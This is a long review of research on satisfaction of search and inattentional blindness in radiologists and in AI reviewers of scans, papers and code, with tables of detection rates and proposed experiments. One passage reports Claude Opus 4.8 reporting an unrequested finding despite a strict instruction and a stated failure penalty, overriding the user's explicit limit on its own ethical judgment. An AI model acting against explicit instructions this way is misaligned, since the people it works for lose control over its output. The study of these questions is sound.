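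Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that the first finding affects recognition. Samuel and colleagues (1995) found that radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed on chest X-rays. A longer search would not have helped if they had looked at the abnormality and failed to recognise it. But in simpler laboratory displays, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues concluded in their review that no single theory explains all the results.

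### Two studies with matched images

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students. They used computer-generated breast images with up to two lesions, each either a mass or a speck of calcium. For each of 15 images with two lesions, they made two copies, each with one lesion removed. Seven more images had no lesion.

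Hollingworth and colleagues hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions, one with an obvious face, one with a faint face and one with both, and each participant saw only one version. They tested 60 untrained people and 18 radiologists, who had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

| Study and observers | Hit rate, target alone | Hit rate, with another target | False alarms, one target | False alarms, two targets |
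|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast images, 34 experienced readers and 42 students | 52.2% | 29.6% | 51–56% | 34–41% |
| Faint faces, 60 untrained people | 58.3% | 48.1% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Faint faces, 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The drop in the breast images is probably exaggerated. The 29.6% is the hit rate for whichever lesion the observer did not find first, so it depends partly on chance. An observer with a 52.2% chance of finding each lesion, independently of the other, would find both in 27% of images and at least one in 77%. Among the images with a first finding, the observer would find the second lesion in 27 out of 77, or 35%. About 17 of the drop's 23 percentage points could therefore appear without any satisfaction of search. The bias is smaller if one lesion is much easier to find than the other. Matched images control for how difficult each lesion is, but not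 for this chance effect.

The breast images also gave mixed evidence on perceptual set. Students found 37% of second lesions when they were the same kind as the first, but only 19% when they were a different kind. Experienced readers found about 30% in both cases. They may have switched more readily between looking for masses and looking for calcium because they had learned that the two can occur together.

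The hidden-face result still holds after Becker's correction. After finding the obvious face first, untrained people detected 46.2% of the faint ones, compared with the 55.4% expected if the detections were independent. Radiologists detected 47.4%, compared with an expected 66.3%.

Hollingworth and colleagues also found early stopping. Excluding the time spent reporting a face, untrained participants searched for 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face and missed the faint one. Those who searched longer after finding an obvious face also showed a smaller loss (a correlation of −0.32). Radiologists spent 31.9 seconds on a scene when they missed a lone faint face and 21.2 seconds when they had found the obvious one, even though the second figure includes the time they took to report it.

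Some of this early stopping was reasonable. Only a third of the scenes with an obvious face also contained a faint one, whereas half of the scenes without an obvious face did. Participants who sensed this had less reason to continue after finding an obvious face. Wolfe compares the decision to picking berries, where the best strategy is to leave a bush once it yields less than the average for the field. This gathers many berries quickly, but it is unsuitable for a radiologist, who must find every tumour.

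### A stricter criterion or poorer discrimination

In each row of the table, false alarms fell along with hits. For the untrained people looking for faint faces, the hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.9 for a target alone and 1.8 with another target, while c rises from 0.74 to 0.95. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rate for single targets includes scenes with only an obvious face, but the drop in hits looks more like the result of a stricter criterion than a loss of discriminability.

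Early stopping produces the same pattern, because an observer who searches for less time has fewer chances to find a real target or report a false one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to time the search as well as count hits and false alarms.

The findings of Berbaum's group on chest X-rays changed in a similar direction. When researchers reanalysed the early studies, which used X-ray film, they found mainly that hits fell while false alarms stayed the same. In later studies with digital X-rays, according to Adamo and colleagues' review, hits and false alarms usually fell together, because the added nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. Nobody knows why the pattern changed, but differences in viewing time did not seem to explain it.

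Suppose a radiologist has a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate without the nodule, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. With the nodule, the hit rate falls to 55%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, d′ falls to about 1.0, and the radiologist has become worse at telling abnormalities from normal tissue. If the false-alarm rate falls to 11%, d′ is unchanged, and the radiologist could recover the lost hits by reporting weaker suspicions, which would also return the false-alarm rate to 20%.

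### AI reviewers and crowded files

The evidence from AI reviewers mostly lacks the control that Berbaum's group introduced. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had an AI model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in code files. They then asked five models, including the one that had planted the flaws, to list all the kinds of flaw present. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw, 62% in those with three, 54% in those with five and 46% in those with nine. Pushkar and colleagues describe this as "giving up" after a few findings.

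The flaws in the files with several flaws differed from those in the files with one, so they may have been harder to recognise. The model that planted them also had to insert all of a file's flaws in one rewrite, and any flaw it left out would count as a miss. In Python, Llama's hit rate rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine.

The figures also suggest that there is no fixed limit on the number of findings. In C, Llama correctly named an average of about 0.9, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2 flaws as the number planted rose from one to nine, so it did not simply stop at the first finding.

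An error's position could also distort such counts. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, found that models most often missed errors in the middle third of a document. If extra errors tend to fall in the middle, the hit rate will drop even if no error affects the detection of another.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Their benchmark gives AI reviewers altered copies of real scientific papers, each with four planted errors of different types. They chose the severity of each error independently, so chance determines whether the other errors in the same copy are subtle, clear or blatant. If a blatant error distracts a reviewer or ends its search, the reviewer should miss more of the other errors in that copy.

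Reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst of an error's three neighbours was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The 47% is based on few errors, because only about one error in 27 would have three subtle neighbours. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower with a blatant worst neighbour than with a clear one (95% interval for the change: −11.8 to +1.2).

This result is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the 10-point drop among untrained people looking for faint faces. The comparison is indirect, because a neighbouring blatant error matters only if the reviewer finds it. Averaged over the four error types, the better reviewers found 56–67% of blatant errors and 38–51% of clear ones. Many copies with a blatant error therefore gave the reviewer no extra finding, which would dilute any effect.

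The main limitation is that every altered copy contained four errors. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore cannot show whether the mere presence of other errors reduces detection. If the presence of other errors, however mild, lowered detection by 10 points, all three figures would be 10 points too low, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Reviewing the same work twice

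If a first finding makes a reviewer miss other errors, a second review might recover them. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors of different types. In one condition, the model reviewed each piece once, in the session that had produced it. In another, it reviewed each piece twice in that session, with the first review still visible during the second.

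The repeated review found more errors about whether the work suited its setting than a single review in a fresh session did (16% against 13%), but fewer errors that could mislead the audience (12% against 19%). The gain on the first type was about three detections in 90 reviews. Song suggested that repetition shifts attention between types of error without improving detection overall, but called this a hypothesis because the experiment did not track individual errors from one pass to the next.

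A comparison of one and two reviews in the same session is more direct. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the single review because its records might not be the model's own output. The exclusion changes the picture:

| Type of error | One review, all runs | One review, after exclusion | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 44% | 50% | 40% |
| Inconsistent | 32% | 35% | 31% |
| Unsuited to its setting | 12% | 18% | 16% |
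| Misleading for the audience | 16% | 18% | 12% |
| Missing content | 17% | 20% | 14% |

With all runs included, the second review seemed to do better on one type and worse on the other four. After the exclusion, it did worse on all five, so there is no longer a sign of a shift between types.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up, used the same 30 pieces of work and ran every review in a fresh session. A single review found an average of 2.6 of the five planted errors and made 5.2 false findings. In one two-round version, the second reviewer saw questions about the work and the author's answers, and found about 0.4 more of the planted errors while adding more than three false findings. In another, a second reviewer that saw only the work also found about 0.4 more, with 4.5 false findings.

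Song attributes the false findings to pressure to report something new once the real errors have run out. But nearly half of the planted errors remained after the first round, so the reviewer had run out only of errors it could easily find. Some of the "false" findings may also have been real flaws that nobody planted.

The reviewer that saw only the work had no record of the first findings, yet it found hardly any more of the missed errors. If those findings had been the main reason for the misses, a fresh start might have helped more. But the test is weak because the errors found in the first round were still in the text, so a fresh reviewer could find them again and then miss the same errors as before. A better test, suggested by Cain's experiment, would be to repair the errors found in the first round and give the corrected text to new sessions. Other new sessions should get the unrepaired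 text, to show how much a new attempt helps by itself.

### What could happen in a language model

The simplest possible cause is a limit on the number of findings. A prompt may ask for the three most serious problems, the software may cut off a long answer, or training may have led the model to write reviews of a certain length. Suppose a reviewer lists its five strongest suspicions and a subtle error ranks fifth. Adding a blatant error pushes the subtle one off the list, although the evidence for it is unchanged. The limit would also push out false findings, so hits and false alarms would fall together.

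*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows that the number of errors a model reports can depend strongly on the number it is told to expect. Yang gave six models 123 short passages and stated an exact error count for each, which was either two above or two below the true count. The difference of four between the high and low counts changed the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7 in four GPT and Claude models, but by only about 0.2 in two Gemini models. On one passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when the prompt gave no count and only two when the prompt said there were two.

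The prompt gave Yang's models the number, so the experiment does not show that models limit their findings when the prompt gives no number. Llama's averages in C files with many flaws show that any such limit would have to rise with the number of flaws. Even so, if a model aims for roughly a certain number of findings, listing an obvious error leaves fewer places on its list for a subtle one.

An early verdict could have a similar effect. If the task is to decide whether a file is safe, the model can answer "unsafe" after finding one serious flaw, without looking for more. Smith and Tuddenham proposed something close to this for radiologists. Stopping after the first flaw does no harm if the only decision is whether to block the file, but it does if a programmer repairs that flaw and assumes the rest is sound.

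Language models may also show something like perceptual set. A model writes each word based on all the text before it, including its own earlier findings. After listing two arithmetic errors, it may be more likely to report a third than to report a misquoted source. Song's experiments do not test this, because they do not record how one finding affects the next.

Other causes of human misses have no direct counterpart in models. A model does not get tired or move its eyes. People can also overlook a second target for up to half a second after finding the first, and models have no similar lapse. Nor does finding an error make a model forget the file, since the whole text usually remains available while it writes. In models that read strictly from left to right, a finding written after the file, like a cue placed there, affects only how the model uses what it has already read. But an AI agent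 that opens more files after its first finding reads them with that finding already in its context.

### The experiment with single-error copies

To test for satisfaction of search in AI reviewers, researchers need four otherwise identical versions of each document: one clean, one with only a subtle error, one with only a blatant error, and one with both. The main comparison is between how often the reviewer identifies the subtle error when it appears alone and how often it does so when the blatant error is also present. A flag should count as detecting the subtle error only if it describes that error, because the reviewer may have flagged the document for the blatant one.

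Researchers should also count false findings in every version. If the reviewer reports both the subtle error and false findings less often when the blatant error is present, the cause could be a stricter criterion, a shorter search or a limit on findings. Asking for an exhaustive list, with ample room to write it, would show how much of the drop comes from a limit. If only reports of the subtle error fall, the reviewer has become worse at recognising it.

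People looking for the hidden faces could learn how often two targets occurred together, but an AI reviewer cannot learn this if it gets each version in a new session.

The main obstacle is cost. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated that giving each of their errors its own copy would take 12 altered copies per paper instead of three. Reviewing the 60 additional copies needed for just five papers would cost about as much as their whole benchmark on astrophysics papers. A smaller test could keep the existing copies and, for each one that contains a subtle error, add a new copy that keeps one such error and removes the other three. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of errors in scientific papers, already plants errors by altering the text behind a single claim.

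The test would still need to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds 50% of subtle errors when no other error is present, about 385 independent reviews of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%. Pairing the versions of each document could reduce that number. Running the same few documents many times would not be an adequate substitute, because it would show little about how the reviewer handles other errors.

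## What is missed outside the assigned task

A radiologist searching a chest scan for lung nodules can overlook a breast tumour in the same scan. This is called inattentional blindness. Unlike satisfaction of search, it can happen before the radiologist has found anything. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a ball game and count the passes between players in white shirts. About half of the viewers did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

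A language model asked for a detailed report on a nodule may similarly leave out a life-threatening condition that the same text describes. It is harder in this case to tell whether the model overlooked the condition or only did as the user asked.

### Other reasons for the same miss

An observer can fail to report something in plain view for several reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Explanation | What happens | Test |
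|---|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | The task directs attention elsewhere, and the observer does not expect the problem | Give the same material with a broader task |
| Divided attention | The observer knows that such a problem may appear but is busy with something else | Compare observers with and without a warning |
| Satisfaction of search | A first finding makes the observer miss another | Remove the first finding |
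| Poor visibility | The problem is too faint to see | Ask the observer to look only for that problem |
| Decision not to report | The observer notices the problem but considers it outside the task | Ask about it afterwards |

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a true test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, the observer must be able to do the main task without detecting it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. Each participant can therefore provide only one trial, because anyone who has noticed an unexpected object, such as a gorilla, or answered a question about one, will watch for it in later trials.

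Whether a miss comes from inattentional blindness or divided attention affects the choice of remedy. Tests of attention help predict who will miss a second target in a search. But Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which found that such tests hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object. So a hospital could not prevent misses of unexpected objects by hiring people with better attention. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or a different task.

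### Doctors and unexpected findings

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the gorilla test with real disease, which radiologists do need to notice. Fifty radiologists marked nodules on a series of chest CT scans, the last of which also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and after that whether the scan showed signs of each disease. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the tumour and 15 (30%) missed the lymph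 nodes. Even these figures may be too low, because asking about a specific disease can lead people to say they saw it when they hadn't. Three of the 17 who said that the scan showed breast cancer had answered no to at least one of the more general questions.

To check that both diseases were visible, the team showed the scan to 30 other radiologists online, with a list of possible findings to tick. One missed the tumour, three missed the lymph nodes, and nobody ticked either disease on a normal scan. But the list named both diseases, so this group had a cue to the kind of problem. The comparison therefore shows that radiologists miss far more when the task names only a different disease than when it names the right one, but not how many they would miss if asked simply to report everything.

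Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who saw the tumour. This may be partly because experts learn where not to look. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a study in which radiologists searched an average of only 26% of the lung tissue, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Searching this way is efficient for finding nodules but can leave other areas unexamined. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the tumour was outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside it, closer to where radiologists look for nodules. Radiologists who missed the tumour had looked at it for an average of half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who found it, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

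A question from a colleague can narrow attention in the same way. A patient with a dark spot on the white of one eye was referred to an eye hospital to rule out melanoma. Hults and colleagues report that all twelve ophthalmologists who examined him correctly concluded that the spot was a metal fragment from an old injury, but 11 of them missed the signs of iron poisoning. The iris of the injured eye had turned visibly darker, and without surgery to remove the metal the patient was likely to go blind. This is only one case, and no comparison group examined the patient without the question about melanoma, so some of the doctors might have missed the darker iris anyway.

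Hults and colleagues also describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which the routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. The hit rate was 65% without the cue and about 93% with it. The study included no patients without lesions, so it could not measure false alarms.

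A narrow request does not always have this effect. In another study in the review, radiologists read abdominal scans after learning whether the patients were donating a liver or a kidney. They searched the named organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. However, each radiologist saw several abnormal scans and may have started to expect problems anywhere.

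People also miss things in written text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong there. 75% of the doctors flagged it when it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, but only 22% did when it described a normal eye examination in the middle of a body scan report. Kates and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. Doctors asked to describe abnormalities could also reasonably leave out a normal eye examination.

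### How large the effect is, and how sure

The table compares how many people noticed unexpected items when their task was broader or easier and when it was narrower or harder. The first two rows come from Williams and colleagues, and the others come from studies reviewed by Hults and colleagues.

| Unexpected item | Observers | Broader or easier task | Narrower or harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
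| Breast tumour | Radiologists | 29 of 30 | 17 of 50 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | Radiologists | 27 of 30 | 35 of 50 |
| Screw or displaced nerve | Surgeons and trainees steering a camera | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Surgical clip | Students and junior doctors guiding a probe | 9 of 10 | 14 of 40 |
| Swab at the edge of a video | Surgeons and trainees | 16 of 34 | 3 of 39 |
| Stitch in the centre of the same video | Surgeons and trainees | 31 of 34 | 35 of 39 |

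In the camera and probe studies, the right-hand column shows people with computer-generated guidance. The guidance helped them navigate but made them miss more. In the video study, the column shows people who counted instrument movements instead of simply watching. Counting greatly reduced detection of the swab at the edge but not of the stitch in the centre.

Most of these groups are small. For each of the 14 papers, Hults and colleagues also found at least one reason to doubt that it measured inattentional blindness. The most common reason was that a study included several unexpected items. An observer with an independent 50% chance of noticing each of two items has a 75% chance of noticing at least one, and may then start looking for more. Hults and colleagues also count the breast tumour as possibly expected, because radiologists know they should report incidental findings. They therefore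 leave open whether many of these errors were inattentional blindness or divided attention, but they do not doubt that the errors occur.

### The inattentional-gap study

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow instruction has a similar effect on AI. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with a build-up of pressure that can kill), to make 64 short radiology texts. Four models received each text with three different instructions:

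- The **focused** instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The **strict** instruction told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.
- The **open** instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

Shin defines the gap for each model m and item i. R is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not:

gap(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i)

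A model's overall gap is the average gap across only the items it reports when asked openly. This excludes findings the model cannot detect at all, much as studies of people check that participants can see the object when they have no other task.

However, averaging only over items with an R_open of 1 can create a gap where none exists, because each item's gap can be 0 or 1 but never −1. A model that randomly mentioned 80% of findings under any instruction would appear to have a gap of 20%. Researchers could avoid this by asking openly twice, using the first set of answers to choose the items and the second to measure the gap. The problem hardly affects Shin's radiology texts, because the models reported nearly every finding when asked openly.

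Shin later gave 24 of the texts to three larger models. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding.

| Model | Texts | Focused | Strict | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
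| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% (both instructions) | 83–96% (both instructions) | 100% |

The focused column is the most important because a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule is ordinary and leaves the model free to mention anything else. The models usually did the assigned work well. In a second run, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini completed the work-up but left out the dangerous finding in 69–75% of the texts. They would have scored well on a test of the work-up alone.

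Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the rest. In one answer, it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". When Shin then told it that mentioning any other finding or safety warning would count as failure, it still reported the finding in 96% of the texts. Larger models did not generally do better, since GPT-4o left out as much as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Shin suggests that companies may weight following instructions and reporting dangers differently in training, but the study did not test this.

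Shin also wrote 36 driving texts that combined a report on the vehicle ahead with a hazard, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58–97% of these texts with the focused instruction and in 8–33% with the strict one. Shin attributes the smaller gap to the hazards being more obvious, but the task was also different.

### How far to trust the figures

The percentages are less precise than they would be with 64 independent texts, because the texts share a small set of building blocks. Taking this into account, Shin gives a range of 0–23% for GPT-4o's 8% and 33–73% for Haiku's 53%.

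Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5, judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin, the only author. They agreed closely, but no doctor took part. Both judges were also among the models under test. Haiku's main results did not change when Shin rescored its answers without Haiku as a judge. Shin describes no such check for GPT-4o-mini.

The judges also read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning at the end of a long report. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read complete answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported only 19–20% of the dangerous findings, though this was about twice the earlier rate. Shin does not give the corresponding rates for the Claude models.

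GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, which left only 21 usable pairs for the strict instruction and nine for the focused one. The remaining answers are probably the ones it reasoned about least, so they are weak evidence that reasoning does not help.

Newer models have since come out and may behave differently. Opus 4.8 differed from the other two Claude models, so results for one model may not hold for another from the same company.

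### The star on the X-ray

Shin's second experiment was closer to the gorilla studies. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything visible. When asked to count, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku mentioned it in 50% of the images and Sonnet in 54%. When asked to describe the images, the four models mentioned it in 79–96% of the images.

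The instruction to describe everything also contained the words "including anything unexpected or artificial", which are a cue to the kind of object to look for. The experiment therefore compares a task that directs attention elsewhere with a cued search, much as the study by Williams and colleagues did with its two groups of radiologists. The gap would probably be smaller if the instruction only asked for a description.

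Shin also checked how often the models reported an artificial object when there was none, using 11 of the images without a star or disc. No model did so while counting ribs. When asked openly, GPT-4o did so in 36% of the images, Sonnet in 18%, GPT-4o-mini in 9% and Haiku in none. All four still distinguished images with an object from those without one well above chance when asked openly, with d′ between 1.4 and 2.3.

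Judging roughly from these figures, the counting task seems to have made Sonnet's criterion for mentioning the star stricter without reducing its ability to detect it. For the images with a star, d′ is about 1.9 with the open instruction and 1.8 while counting, whereas c rises from about −0.1 to 0.8. But these estimates depend on just two false alarms in 11 images. The same comparison is impossible for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini because they never mentioned an object while counting.

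Shin later found that two pairs of the 12 images were duplicates and that two other images were not X-rays. The pattern held without these images. In the rest, whenever a model mentioned an object while counting, it had also mentioned it when asked openly, so random variation in the answers cannot explain the gap.

### A second reader with an open task

Shin's remedy resembles the extra reviewer Hults and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o-mini wrote focused reports on 24 radiology texts and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original text, looked for critical findings the report had left out, and caught all 24.

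Shin also tested the second reader on 24 similar texts without a dangerous finding. Sonnet raised false alerts on three of them (12%) but invented no emergencies. One alert was an objection to the advice about the nodule, and the other two were about the report leaving out statements that something was normal or stable.

With only 24 texts of each kind, the true hit rate could be as low as 86%, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Even at a 12% false-alarm rate, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if omissions were rare. If 10 of 1,000 reports left out a dangerous finding, the second reader would flag those 10 and about 120 others, so someone would have to check about 13 flags for each real omission.

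The second reader also had an easy task. The texts were short and stated the dangerous finding plainly, and Sonnet had already reported nearly all such findings when given an open instruction, so the second reader may not have needed the first report. Running the open instruction separately and adding its findings to the focused report might work just as well, but Shin did not compare the two methods. Neither method would help with an error that the model cannot detect even with an open instruction.

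Shin proposes a test for approving AI systems with narrow tasks. A system would pass if, while doing its assigned task, it reported a fixed share of the unrequested dangers that it reports under an open-ended instruction. But a system that finds few dangers under any instruction could pass easily, so the test would also need a minimum hit rate under the open-ended instruction.

### Overlooked clues and a gorilla in the data

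*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes inattentional blindness in language models, but it measures whether they use a clue that the question does not mention. Each of its 2,246 multiple-choice questions asks what would happen in a short story under some assumption, and the right answer also depends on a clue elsewhere in the story. One of the wrong options fits the question but ignores the clue, and the 21 models chose it in 9–21% of cases.

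A model that ignores the clue in this test fails the assigned task, whereas Shin's models completed theirs and left out something else. Cai and colleagues also did not check whether each model could use the clue when asked about it directly, so some errors may reflect poor reasoning. Prompting models to work out how the story, question and options were related raised their scores by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

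The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 67.9% of the questions correctly but got every question about a story right for only 42.8% of the stories. With an average of 3.3 questions per story, independent errors would produce a perfect score for only about 27% of stories. The gap between the two figures is therefore no evidence of unstable reasoning, although Cai and colleagues interpret such gaps that way.

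Yanai and Lercher ran a test with students that was closer to the original gorilla experiment. They gave the students data on people's body mass index and daily steps, which formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students who had a specific hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than those who explored the data freely. Chiraag Gohel tried the same data on language models in *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) and concluded that they failed to notice the gorilla.

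One reader in the online discussion *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?* sent the plot to GPT-4o and asked only what it saw. The model described a cartoonish figure and, after a further question, compared it to a gorilla or monkey. A commenter there suggested that the earlier messages in Gohel's chat, all about summary statistics, had kept the model on that subject. That would fit Shin's results, but one exchange with one model is only anecdotal evidence.

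### Blind or obedient?

The main objection to Shin's interpretation is that a model told to report only the nodule is following its instructions when it leaves out the collapsed lung, so the omission is no evidence that the model failed to detect the collapse.

Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiments also missed the gorilla because they were told to count passes. In this view, instructions direct attention in both people and models, so obedience is how the effect occurs rather than a competing explanation. The open instruction then shows that the model could have reported the finding. Shin adds that obedience increases the danger, because the better a model follows a badly chosen task, the more reliably it omits what the task does not mention.

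The second part of this reply is convincing, because a collapsed lung endangers the patient equally whether the model missed it or noticed it and did not report it. The first part is weaker. The people counting passes had no instruction against mentioning a gorilla, and about half said they had not seen one when researchers asked them afterwards. Shin's strict instruction, by contrast, forbade other findings, and Shin did not test whether the models had noticed what they left out. The focused instruction is a fairer comparison, but a model could still reasonably take it to mean that the user wanted only the nodule.

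Shin's own results mostly suggest that the models detected the findings but did not report them. A third experiment varied how many questions about the nodule the model had to answer. With one question, the four original models almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three, Haiku mentioned it in 88% of the texts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still never did. If the nodule task used up a limited supply of attention, more questions should have made omissions more common, as counting instruments did for the surgeons, but Haiku's omissions became less common. The models' average answer also grew from 189 characters to 1,046, so a single narrow question may have called for a short answer. Shin also concludes that the effect comes from what the models report, not from a human-like limit on perception.

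If a model notices other problems but doesn't report them, it may be enough to add a sentence to the monitor's instructions inviting it to mention anything else that is serious. If the narrow task changes how the model reads, so that it misses those problems, that sentence may not help, and the monitor would need a separate reading with an open task.

### Telling silence from blindness

Researchers who study people usually ask about the object after it has disappeared. Even then, a person who doesn't report it may have seen it and forgotten it. The method works worse for language models, because the text normally stays in the context and the model can use it again. If GPT-4o named the collapsed lung after a follow-up question, it might have noticed the lung the first time or only when asked.

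A better experiment would examine the internal states of open-weight models, as Laubrock did with texts by people and AI:

1. Write pairs of texts that are identical except that one contains a dangerous finding and the other a harmless statement in its place.
2. Put either the open or the focused instruction before each text, so that it can affect how the model reads.
3. For each instruction, train a simple classifier to tell dangerous texts from harmless ones using the model's internal states.
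4. Test both classifiers on kinds of danger that were not in their training texts, so that they cannot succeed by recognising particular words.

If the classifiers work equally well under both instructions but the focused reports omit the danger, the model has encoded the danger internally without reporting it. If the classifier for the focused instruction does much worse, the task has changed how the model processes its input, which would be closer to blindness. Even a successful classifier would not prove that the model uses this information. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the relevant internal state and seeing whether the open report changes.

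Another test would not require access to a model's internal states. Shin cites a 2024 study by Nartker, Zhou and Firestone in which people who missed an unexpected object still had some sensitivity to its features. Researchers could similarly compare what a model writes about the nodule with and without a collapsed lung also described in the text. If the model recommends more urgent follow-up when the collapsed lung is described, but doesn't mention it, the description must have influenced the model. If the advice stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model could have noticed the collapsed lung and still judged the nodule separately.

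## AI reviewers of papers and code, with and without cues

In 2023, Liu and Shah constructed 13 papers, each with one deliberate error, and gave them to GPT-4. According to *FLAWS*, GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors. A review also has other purposes, such as judging whether the work is new, so GPT-4 may have noticed some errors and left them out. The gain could also come from a lower criterion for reporting errors. Later experiments are larger, and some also count false findings.

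### One sentence or 6,000 words

The largest comparison of this kind, a benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, contains 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concern citations, numbers, mathematics or "general issues", which range from typos to contradictions between sections. A review scores a hit only if a panel of three language models judges that it identifies the planted error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions blind and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a hit that the researcher rejected.

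The short prompt is one sentence, which begins "Write a referee report for this scientific paper". The long prompt has almost 6,000 words, names the types of error and explains how to check for each. The table shows the hit rates with each prompt. Claude Code is an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run programs.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Gain (points) | Machine learning | Gain (points) |
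|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | +16.6 | 43.9% → 72.2% | +28.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | +0.8 | 63.9% → 81.1% | +17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | +25.4 | 11.1% → 51.1% | +40.0 |
| Claude Code | 28.8% → 61.0% | +32.2 | 34.4% → 73.3% | +38.9 |

All the gains except GPT-5.5's in astrophysics are too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve with the long prompt because, even with a one-sentence prompt, it found 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 13% and 2% for Gemini.

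Naming a type of error helps little if the reviewer lacks the evidence to judge it. With the long prompt, the three models found only 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 47% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. Their own system, Skepthical, is required to download and read the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

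The false-positive rate in this benchmark is the share of a reviewer's flags on unaltered papers that are clearly wrong. It differs from the false-alarm rate and can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but it also cut total flags from 131 to 69, so the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found more planted errors and raised fewer false flags per unaltered paper, which a lower criterion alone cannot explain.

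The long prompt raised some of the other reviewers' rates and lowered others. In astrophysics, it raised Opus 4.7's rate from 1.0% to 5.2% but lowered Claude Code's from 7.4% to 3.5%. In machine learning, it raised the rates of all three single models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. Half of all false positives were flags about mathematics.

### Half as many general comments

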